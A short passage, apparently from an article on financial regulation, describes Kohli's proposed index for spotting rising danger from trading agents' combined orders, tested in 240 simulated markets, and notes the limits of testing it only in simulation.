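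Regulators would also need to know when the danger is growing. Kohli proposes an index based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact. Across 240 simulated markets, it explained 56% of the variation in later extreme selling, whereas the concentration of providers explained none. Platforms could supply the combined orders without revealing any client's trades. But Kohli tested the index in the same kind of simulated market that inspired it, and data on real agents' orders do not yet exist at scale.
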